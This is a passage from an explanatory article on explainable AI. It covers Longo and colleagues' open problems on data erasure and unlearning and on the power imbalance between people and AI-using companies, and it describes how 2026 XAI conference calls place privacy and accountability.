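But two of the 27 problems bring privacy and accountability back into the field. One concerns the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask an organization to erase their data. If a company has trained a large model on someone's records, deleting the records does not remove their influence on the model. Longo and colleagues suggest that explanations could show which data affected an output and help people verify that the model has "unlearned" their data, but do not demonstrate a method. Such explanations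 could also reveal other people's records.

The other problem is the imbalance of power between individuals and the companies that use AI. Longo and colleagues say that explanations are not enough, and that the people affected also need ways to contest decisions, as well as justifications showing that the decisions were lawful and fair. They want the XAI community to shift its attention to the imbalance, and propose involving affected people in designing systems. For the bank, this might mean consulting borrowers before it decides which data to use. This would be a substantial change for computer scientists, since improving an explanation algorithm would not give borrowers a say in the system's design.

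The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, held annually since 2023, has similarly broad boundaries. Ferreira (2025) invited researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and social science to submit papers to the 2026 meeting. In *The 4th World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Barbon (2025) attributed the growing emphasis on explainable systems to the complexity of models and to legal requirements. The French research network GDR IASIS wrote in a notice that research had shifted towards the structure of explanations and human-centred AI.

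ATB's *4th World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* lists technical methods, ethics, psychology, social questions, law, and safety and security among the 2026 conference's main topics. Accountability fits most naturally under ethics and law, and privacy under law or security. The *Call for Papers* for another 2026 meeting, the XTAI symposium, gives accountability a more prominent position by naming accountable systems as an aim, alongside interpretable and trustworthy ones.

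These calls show which subjects the organizers welcomed, but not how many papers they received on each or whether the authors worked together. At the same conference, a lawyer could present a paper on who must explain a refused loan and a computer scientist could present a faster way to calculate SHAP values, without either using the other's work.
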